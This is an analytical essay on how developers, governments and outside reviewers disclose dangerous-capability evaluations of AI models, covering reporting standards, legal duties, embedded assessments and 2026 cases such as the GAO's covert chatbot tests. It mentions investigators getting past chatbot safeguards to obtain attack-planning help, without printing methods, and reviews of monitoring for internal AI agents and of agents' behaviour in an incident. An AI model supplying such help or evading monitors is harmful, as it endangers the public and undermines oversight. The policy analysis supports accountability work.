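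| Marking | Public, unless it reveals dangerous abilities | Marking model, sample instructions and any check against experts | Whether the marking looks reliable |
| Version of Larch | Usually public | Version, active safeguards and any difference from the released model | Whether the result applies to the released model |
| Prompts, scaffold and limits | Trusted networks, with hours and general approach public | In the report, or shared with a third party that vouches for them | Under the Forum's scheme, little about the quality of the effort; under STREAM, more |
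| Scores of Larch and the specialists | Usually public | Scores, margins of error, number of runs and the specialists' working conditions | Whether chance could explain Larch's lead |
| Reasons for the conclusion | Trusted networks, with the risk level public | Main evidence, what would have changed the conclusion, and any disagreement | Under STREAM, whether the conclusion follows from the evidence |
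| Way past the refusals | Private until fixed | How hard the testers tried, with the method left out | Nothing about the method |

If the developer follows only the Forum's scheme, a reader learns that Larch beat the specialists and that the developer still considers it below the threshold. The detailed reasoning goes to trusted experts. If the developer also follows STREAM, the reader learns that the developer chose a 40% cut-off before the test, that Larch scored well above it, and that the developer's conclusion therefore depends on the red-teaming. Larch could still be below the threshold, but the reader now knows to ask who the red-teamers were and what they tried.

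The public can't repeat the test under either scheme because the questions stay private. Readers can calculate whether the margin of error is plausible for 120 questions, but they would need access to both the questions and the model to confirm that Larch answered 78 correctly and that the questions resemble the problems a novice would have in a laboratory.

If Larch had scored 30%, its score would be below 40% even at the top of the margin of error, so the developer could claim that Larch lacks the ability. The main doubt would then be whether the testing had elicited Larch's full ability, and the experts who want more openness about such claims would have good reason to ask for the prompts and scaffold. If the developer had concluded that Larch crossed the threshold, the Forum would let it publish little more than that conclusion. STREAM would still require the rest of the report, with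 a third party vouching for anything too dangerous to publish.

### How three model reports compared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. It uses OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. All three came out before STREAM, so the developers were not trying to follow it.

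Two analysts independently scored most of the benchmarks, though only one did the initial scoring for Gemini. All three authors then discussed the scores and settled remaining disagreements by majority vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment. All three had helped write STREAM, so the results show how far the reports met the authors' own idea of good reporting. The authors acknowledge that other people might score some items differently.

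The comparison counts 23 criteria, apparently because some of the original 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking. Of the 23, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met. The reporting on individual tests met fewer. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biology questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

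No report met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues emphasize three omissions: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Security might explain the missing questions and elicitation details, but the developers could have redacted a question or had a third party vouch for their methods. Security is a weaker excuse for omitting the results that would have changed the conclusion. OpenAI already had internal scores that would suggest a model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests without explaining how they combined into a decision.

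Readers need to know how a developer set up a test, because leaving this out could mislead them about the model. On a test of virology troubleshooting, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the group behind the test, recommends a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have cited it.

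Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the other three. On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini, so that comparison favors Gemini. Even so, the finding that Gemini did as well as experts on most of these tests is more worrying than the finding that it beat earlier Gemini models.

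Other developers published much less. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety practices, compared what seven developers had reported about their main models. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological, chemical and cyber risks but gave no figures. The institute found no results of such tests for DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 3 or Zhipu AI's GLM-4.

Reed and colleagues thought that reports were becoming more detailed. The November edition of the same table, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), provides some support for this. Its entry for a newer Anthropic report lists the elicitation setup, human comparisons and thresholds for ruling dangerous abilities in or out.

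STREAM does not appear to have changed in 2026, although McCaslin and colleagues had planned to update it. No major developer appears to have publicly committed to following it, though some may use it as an internal checklist. GovAI, the research institute where several of STREAM's authors worked, published *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* in October 2026. It still found biological evaluations hard to compare because developers used different methods, baselines and formats, and it recommended a standard format for reporting uplift. If developers had widely adopted STREAM, at least the benchmarks should have been easier to compare.

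Governments have meanwhile worked on broader guidance. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that NIST's draft on automated benchmarks also covers how to report results, and that it was open for comment until the end of March. In July, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice document from NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes. These documents may make ordinary benchmark reports more consistent, but they aren't a substitute for a standard on biological risk.

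### Why a strong score might still mean safety

A developer can publish plenty of results without explaining why they support its conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) criticizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for this. For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI considered the test nearly too easy to be useful, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below, but close to, its High threshold. It didn't explain why, or what scores would have changed its conclusion.

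The same problem came up in cybersecurity. An OpenAI model solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI concluded that the model had not succeeded often enough to be dangerous, but did not say what score would have been enough. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's cyber scores looked low enough to support its conclusion, but noted that DeepMind had not given a cut-off either.

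He also argued that weak elicitation made models look less capable than they were. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow the model several attempts. He admitted that he had picked examples of bad elicitation and that there was too little public information for a systematic study, so his examples show that serious underestimates happen, but not how often.

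One reader of the post defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, which real work often does. A model might therefore beat experts on a test but be little help on a real project. The same reader agreed that Anthropic had been too opaque, and couldn't see why it had treated Claude Opus 4 as potentially dangerous but not the smaller Sonnet 4.

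This defence is plausible for multiple-choice tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk and clearly outscored the experts. A high score on such a test may be weak evidence of danger, but it can't provide reassurance either, because only a failing score could do that. The developer has to rely on other evidence, such as an uplift study or red-teaming, and should say what it is.

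Developers can also reply that they weigh many kinds of evidence together and can't reduce the decision to a formula in advance. Reed and colleagues accept this, but suggest that developers could still publish an indicative set of results that would point to a higher level of risk, and revise it later if they explained why. This seems a modest request, especially for a company that already uses such thresholds internally.

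Another commenter asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. STREAM offers an answer for how evaluations are reported, but not for the tests themselves. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking of any safety evaluation what the evaluators measured and which claims the result supports. The o3 report gives four measurements and a conclusion but omits most of the reasoning that connects them.

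Stein-Perlman was himself unsure how much difference better reports would make. He doubted that test results had much effect on companies' decisions or did much to inform governments. If he is right, clearer reports would mainly make bad decisions easier to criticise. That would still be useful, since a developer may take more care over a decision it expects to have to defend.

### Two starting points

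ISED, which houses Canada's AI safety institute, favours maximum transparency by default. The Forum is more cautious and would share information more widely only when there is "high confidence" that doing so won't create a hazard. They still agree on many items, including most of ISED's exceptions to transparency, and both would give selected experts more information than they would give the public.

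ISED and the Forum differ most over ordinary test methods. ISED wants evaluators to publish enough detail for others to repeat the test where possible. The Forum would keep detailed methods within trusted networks unless the benchmark is already public. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, such as payment by the developer. The Forum's list doesn't include this, although disclosing a payment wouldn't help an attacker.

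Some of this difference comes from scope. The Forum wrote only about biology, where a mistake could contribute to a pandemic, while ISED wrote about all kinds of evaluations, most of which contain nothing dangerous. ISED also thinks the amount of disclosure should depend on the system's risk, so it might be nearly as cautious as the Forum about a detailed biological test.

The choice of default matters most when nobody can estimate the danger. Hardly anyone can be highly confident that a particular scaffold won't help an attacker, so evaluators following the Forum's default will usually withhold it from the public. Evaluators following ISED's default would normally publish it unless they could identify a way it might help an attacker.

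The Forum's caution about biological details is reasonable, but the same caution is harder to justify for the reasons behind a decision, because those help readers much more than attackers. STREAM's third-party statement is probably the best available compromise for elicitation methods when a competent, independent body has examined the details. If none has and the developer keeps its methods secret, the public should treat a low score as only weak evidence that the model is safe.

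## Legal duties to report, and outside reviewers who can publish

The Forum's tiers and STREAM are voluntary, but the largest developers now have legal duties to report. The main ones come from the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Some are duties to tell an authority, which may keep the information confidential, and others are to publish.

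| Rules | What the developer must provide | Recipient | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Full Model Report | EU AI Office | By the time the model goes on the EU market | In force |
| EU Code | Summary of the Model Report | Public, if needed to assess or reduce the risk | None fixed | In force |
| EU Code | Report of a serious incident | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In force |
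| SB 53 | Report on each new model | Public | By the release date | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53 | Report of a critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
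| RAISE Act | Report of a safety incident | State Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Summary of an independent audit | Public | Yearly | From 1 January 2028 |

Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Model Report explains how the developer tested the model and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and it includes samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office receives the full report, with only the redactions that national security law requires. The developer can remove anything from the public summary that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

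California relies more on publication. Under SB 53, a large developer's report on a new model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't list what a summary must contain, so a developer could comply without giving the scaffold, the number of runs or the score that would have changed its conclusion. The developer can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must keep the full text for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of material it removed and why. That description gives readers some chance of telling whether a redaction was made for security or commercial reasons. New York's law follows California's closely, including on redactions, but gives developers much less time to report an incident.

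SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This gives the frameworks' wording legal weight, but it commits developers to little outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the relevant sentences from three frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". A developer that allowed no outside testing could argue that it had kept any of these promises, and none of the quoted sentences mentions publishing the outside evaluators' findings.

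Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But an auditor who checks only compliance could pass a developer that follows a vague framework.

### How a reviewer can stand in for public detail

These laws mostly give the public summaries. An outside reviewer can partly make up for this by examining the full evidence and publishing a judgement of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did so for part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of the report that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to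 mark each place where its conclusions relied on evidence that the public couldn't see.

Readers still can't check the five passages, so they have to decide whether METR saw enough, had any reason to be lenient, and was free to publish what it thought.

How much access outside evaluators need depends on the question they are trying to answer. The EU Code calls for them to have "appropriate" access but does not define this in practical terms. Charnock and Casper propose three levels of access, which they believe correspond to the Code's different standards.

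| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

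AL1 is a poor basis for confirming that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a low score may only reflect weak elicitation. Evaluators may also want to hide their questions from the developer to avoid contamination. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

An embedded assessment goes further by giving independent evaluators, who usually work in the developer's offices, access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. They can ask a red-teamer what the team didn't try, or compare a written procedure with what staff do. Charnock and colleagues write mainly about the risks of AI agents that developers use internally, but their proposals on access and publication would also suit a review of dangerous-capability tests.

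A reviewer with excellent access may still be lenient if it hopes for more work from the developer. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and to avoid significant commercial ties with the developer and payments that depend on the findings. They also suggest making evaluators wait before they join a company they assessed, and rotating staff between reviews, but with rotation each new team must learn the developer's systems from scratch.

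The reviewer also needs control over the text. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it stated at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. This disclosure was useful, but readers could not tell whether OpenAI would have approved a harsher post. METR had better terms for a broader report on risks at four developers, none of which could block publication.

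Developers still need some right to redact. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed limiting it to material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Under his proposal, a developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The commercial exception is the weak point, since it could cover a training method that explains why a model is dangerous. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators state whether a redaction affects their conclusions, which would at least warn readers when something important is missing.

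### Four ways to publish a review

Suppose an outside reviewer examines the decision that Larch was below its biological threshold. That decision depended on expert red-teamers finding Larch's longer plans unreliable, but the reviewer discovers that the red-teamers worked for only two days and used a poor scaffold. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of publication, and the public would learn something different from each.

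The first option is to publish nothing. The developer might repeat the red-teaming, but nobody outside would know it needed to. The second option is to announce that a review took place and give its purpose and dates, but not its findings. This could be worse than publishing nothing, because people may take the review itself as evidence that Larch passed.

The third option, a summary report, would state that the red-teaming was too weak to support the conclusion and should be repeated. It would also list the reviewer's access and the main uncertainties. The fourth option, a detailed report, would add the methods and evidence, such as how the red-teamers spent the two days and which parts of the scaffold failed. Other experts could then judge whether the reviewer was right to reject the result, but the developer would have more to redact, and publication might take longer.

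Either kind of report could come with an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings as long as the public learns that the review happened. Charnock and colleagues note that this might persuade reluctant developers to take part but would also let them suppress unfavorable findings. If developers seldom used the clause, readers could reasonably suspect serious problems when one did, but they wouldn't know what those problems were.

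Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside reviewers publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that the developer have no power to block them. The developer would publish its own response, with a plan and timetable for each recommendation it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others. They prefer continuous assessment to occasional visits because models, permissions and monitoring change quickly. A developer that decides when to invite reviewers may also pick a time when it expects favorable findings.

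Quarterly reports seem reasonable for companies that release several models a year, but few organisations can do this work. The more time they spend inside one company, the less they have to test other companies' models before release.

### The first two embedded assessments

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and Anthropic fixed one in less than a day. METR thought another weakness would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that working inside the company helped.

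The pilot was narrow. In its public account, METR describes no check of whether staff responded properly when the monitoring raised an alarm, and no formal procedure for escalating a problem that Anthropic refused to fix. METR included the findings in its broader report on the four developers, which omitted some supporting context without marking each omission.

The second assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. In July and August, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. OpenAI gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. At five seconds an entry, one person would need almost 1,700 hours to read the message board.

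The team therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000. It warned in its report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators also couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. Because of these limits, the report is better evidence that the problems it describes exist than that there were no others.

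OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays reporting by Reuters, OpenAI removed non-public information and also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. Even so, protecting secrets can't justify changing the tone, and the narrow redaction right that Charnock and colleagues propose would not have allowed it.

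### What came of the September commitments

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them.

Two unnamed people told Reuters that in private negotiations on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic replied in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

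Anthropic announced much better terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

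Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access than METR but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, although it is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, which covers some of the company's most serious risks. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

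OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developer. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

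The other three agreements are also limited. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run, a narrower job than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

thezvi welcomes this work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise, because the assessors have no access to internal chat, can speak only to certain staff and aren't checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones makes similar criticisms. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the main complaint. Anthropic has come much closer to its promise with METR than OpenAI has with any of the four.

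The access has already led to some published work. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. On 22 October it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which it ran with a Redwood employee. It is too early to tell whether any evaluator will manage to produce detailed reports every quarter.

### Objections to letting reviewers in

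Critics of these arrangements object that evaluators depend on the companies they assess. The developer chooses the evaluator, sets the scope and can decline to renew the agreement. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for full independence, broad access to models and protection from retaliation. Contracts can help by fixing access rights in advance and requiring the developer to give reasons for refusing a request. They can also protect evaluators from legal action over good-faith work and preserve their right to report wrongdoing. But these terms don't oblige a developer to rehire a critical evaluator. Illinois' audits will reduce the problem because developers can't stop having them, but developers will still hire their own auditors.

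Developers worry more about their secrets. An embedded evaluator may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, remember a useful technique and later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can supervise evaluators, provide the computers, restrict what leaves the building and require a waiting period before evaluators work for a rival. An evaluator under these restrictions might pose less risk than an employee who can go straight to a competitor. But if an OpenAI manager sits in on every interview, staff are unlikely to describe problems they haven't raised with management.

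Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and restricts access to the most sensitive even within METR. In 2026, attackers stole one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Such attacks are a reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, which embedded assessments make possible.

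A review may also expose a developer to lawsuits. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the company to hand over its security consultant's report. An evaluator's notes on a failed safeguard could also end up in court. The evaluator can agree to warn the developer of any such demand, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive details confidential. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of the remaining risk, because a review that could never find anything embarrassing would provide little assurance. As long as reviews are voluntary, however, developers that agree to them take on a legal risk that others avoid.

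## What was published and withheld about high-risk models

The table compares four such decisions that developers and governments faced in 2026. Two concern Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The last concerns tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress.

| Decision | What testers found | Published | Withheld, and from whom | What followed |
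|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview, April | It could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser | A long model report, a technical post and details of a few fixed flaws | The model, from all but about 50 organisations; details of unfixed flaws, from the public | Partners found over 10,000 serious flaws, but fixes came slowly |
| UK AI Security Institute on Mythos Preview, April | It completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts | Success rates, limits of the tests and security advice | Transcripts, from the public | A newer version completed a second simulation |
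| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, August and September | It might have Critical cyber ability, and then did | The threshold decision and some scores | The most advanced cyber functions, at first from all but a small group of testers | Release on 3 September |
| GAO on four chatbots, November | All four gave information that could help someone plan an attack | Scenarios, outcomes, the four names and the companies' replies | Prompts, methods and which chatbot gave which answers, from the public | A senator planned hearings |

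### Anthropic's restricted release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that the company's safety framework did not require this restriction. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software got access for defensive work. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among them, and mentions continuing discussions with US officials about the model's abilities.

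Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview was its first for a model it did not put on sale. The report runs to 244 pages, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and some of the detail changes how to interpret the headline results. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that, in one test, the model succeeded 181 times in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for known flaws in the Firefox browser. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. According to the model report, the test left out some of the browser's defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, both since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still beat the older models.

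Anthropic withheld far more about the previously unknown flaws that the model had found. Over 99% of them had no fix yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers immediately. For some of these, Carlini and colleagues published a hash, a short string computed from a document about the flaw. Nobody can practically recover the document from its hash or write a different document with the same hash. After the flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed since April.

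This is a good way to delay disclosure without asking readers to trust a claim forever. But a hash doesn't show that the document is correct, and Anthropic chose which flaws to cover. It promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers, so there is no deadline for documents about flaws it hasn't yet reported.

An outside tester, the British government's AI Security Institute, also published results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges and was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's model report describes what appears to be the same simulation but doesn't name the tester or give the success rate. The institute said it couldn't tell whether the model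 could attack a well-defended system, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial control network. The institute later tested the newer version that Anthropic had given its partners, which completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). By late May, the first failure was no longer reassuring. Testers who publish a failure should name the exact model version and update the result when they test a newer one.

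### Checking Anthropic's figures

Anthropic promised a public update within 90 days and published one after 45, on 22 May. By then, reviewers had checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reports that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported much closer agreement on severity, with contractors giving exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports they checked.

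About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck used Anthropic's public ledger for a further check, comparing Claude's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Of the flaws both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The three samples differ, so the model's judgement didn't necessarily get worse, but the 89% figure now looks too favourable, which outsiders could discover only because Anthropic kept publishing.

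Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger, which listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 as fixed, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two figures. He also doubted Anthropic's claim that about 91% of findings were real, because the company had withdrawn more findings (245) than the ledger listed as fixed. This second objection is weaker, because the withdrawals are 9% of the ledger, about the share expected if 91% of findings are real, and most of the other findings were still waiting for a fix. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it isn't a disinterested critic, but anyone can repeat the count.

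In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic refused to release details and was in effect saying "trust us". Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws, but no comparable reason to publish totals that don't match, since consistent totals would not help attackers.

The central claim, that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, holds up well for exploitation but is harder to judge for finding flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 average in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models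 might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

### OpenAI's two statements about Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

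The August statement was about the evidence as much as the model. A developer can be unable to rule out a dangerous ability because the model did alarmingly well, or because the tests were too easy to show whether it had the ability. The right precautions may be the same in both cases, which is a good reason to make such a statement early. But outsiders need to know which explanation applies before they decide how to respond. Software companies should prepare for an attack tool if the model did alarmingly well, whereas OpenAI should write harder tests if the existing ones were too easy.

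The September statement was a definite claim about the model, so it is easier to compare with published scores. Astra's perfect score on exploiting known flaws supports part of that claim. But a model counts as Critical only if it can find unknown flaws or devise novel attacks, and a score on known flaws can't show that Astra can do either.

This gap would matter more if OpenAI had declared Astra harmless. OpenAI's riskier claim was that its safeguards were good enough to release the model two days later. To judge Astra's 91.5% refusal rate, readers also need to know how skilled the testers were, how useful the model's answers were when it didn't refuse, and whether monitoring would have stopped someone who kept trying.

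OpenAI and Anthropic both announced an alarming ability while limiting who could use it. Anthropic restricted the whole model, whereas OpenAI held back the most advanced functions of a model it was about to sell. Restricting the whole model gave attackers less to use, but it also left most defenders without it. Anthropic later widened access. It says security professionals can apply for one of three tiers under its October programme, all of which include access to its most capable models.

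### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They gave two chatbots a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and the other two a scenario about damage to the electricity grid. All four resisted to some extent, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

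The report, published on 18 November, withholds the prompts, the methods for bypassing the safeguards and what FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) calls the "recipes". It names the four chatbots but does not identify which of them gave which answers. At least one developer knew more than the public, because OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on Astra. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra generally refused more of these requests or gave safer answers, but nobody outside the company verified this.

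Withholding the prompts and recipes was clearly right. A working way around the safeguards could help an attacker the same day, and legislators don't need it to understand the result. The GAO also had a good reason to keep the answers anonymous. It had tested each chatbot once and used different scenarios, so naming them might have led readers to rank them, which the tests couldn't support. But anonymity also prevents customers from asking a particular company about its failure.

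Readers can't check the GAO's conclusion that the plans were "largely viable", but investigators visited sites and consulted outside experts, who confirmed that parts of the plans would work. The report also records mistakes, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event. The GAO didn't test every instruction, and its staff assembled the plans using outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots' answers. OpenAI complained that the report didn't always separate these contributions.

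More importantly, nobody attempted the same task with only a search engine. Anthropic raised this, and the GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. The tests show that investigators could get round the safeguards of all four products, but without that comparison they don't show how much more dangerous the products made anyone. They also don't show how often such attempts succeed, because all four would succeed one time in 16 even if each had only an even chance.

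A more open report could have said how many attempts the investigators made, how experienced they were, and which parts of each plan came from the chatbot, without printing any prompts. The GAO said that the time needed could vary with the user's experience, so "under 12 hours" is hard to interpret without knowing what the investigators already knew.

Timing also affected the report's value. The GAO ran its tests in spring and dated the report 16 October, and the public saw it a month later. The delay gave companies time to strengthen their products, but it also let them reply that the GAO had tested old versions. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) quotes OpenAI making that point. An old result still shows that a company once released a product with safeguards that a few hours' work could defeat, but it provides little evidence about the current product.

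### Who benefited from publication

Defenders benefited most clearly from having access to a model rather than from reading about it. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Maintainers of open-source software benefited from private reports. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws to them that it considered high or critical in severity, and they had fixed 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

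Publication probably helped organisations outside the partnership by warning them to install updates faster and check their own code. Anthropic says the project led many organisations to do this with models already on the market. That is plausible, but Anthropic sells those models and doesn't say how many organisations did so.

Among policymakers, the GAO report had the most visible effect. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested it, said that one of her first hearings as chair of the Senate's homeland security committee would cover AI risks. Her term as chair starts in January, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). Hearings aren't a policy change yet, and she could have called them after a private briefing, but a public report lets other legislators and the companies dispute the evidence. Anthropic's talks with US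 officials about Mythos Preview didn't depend on a public report.

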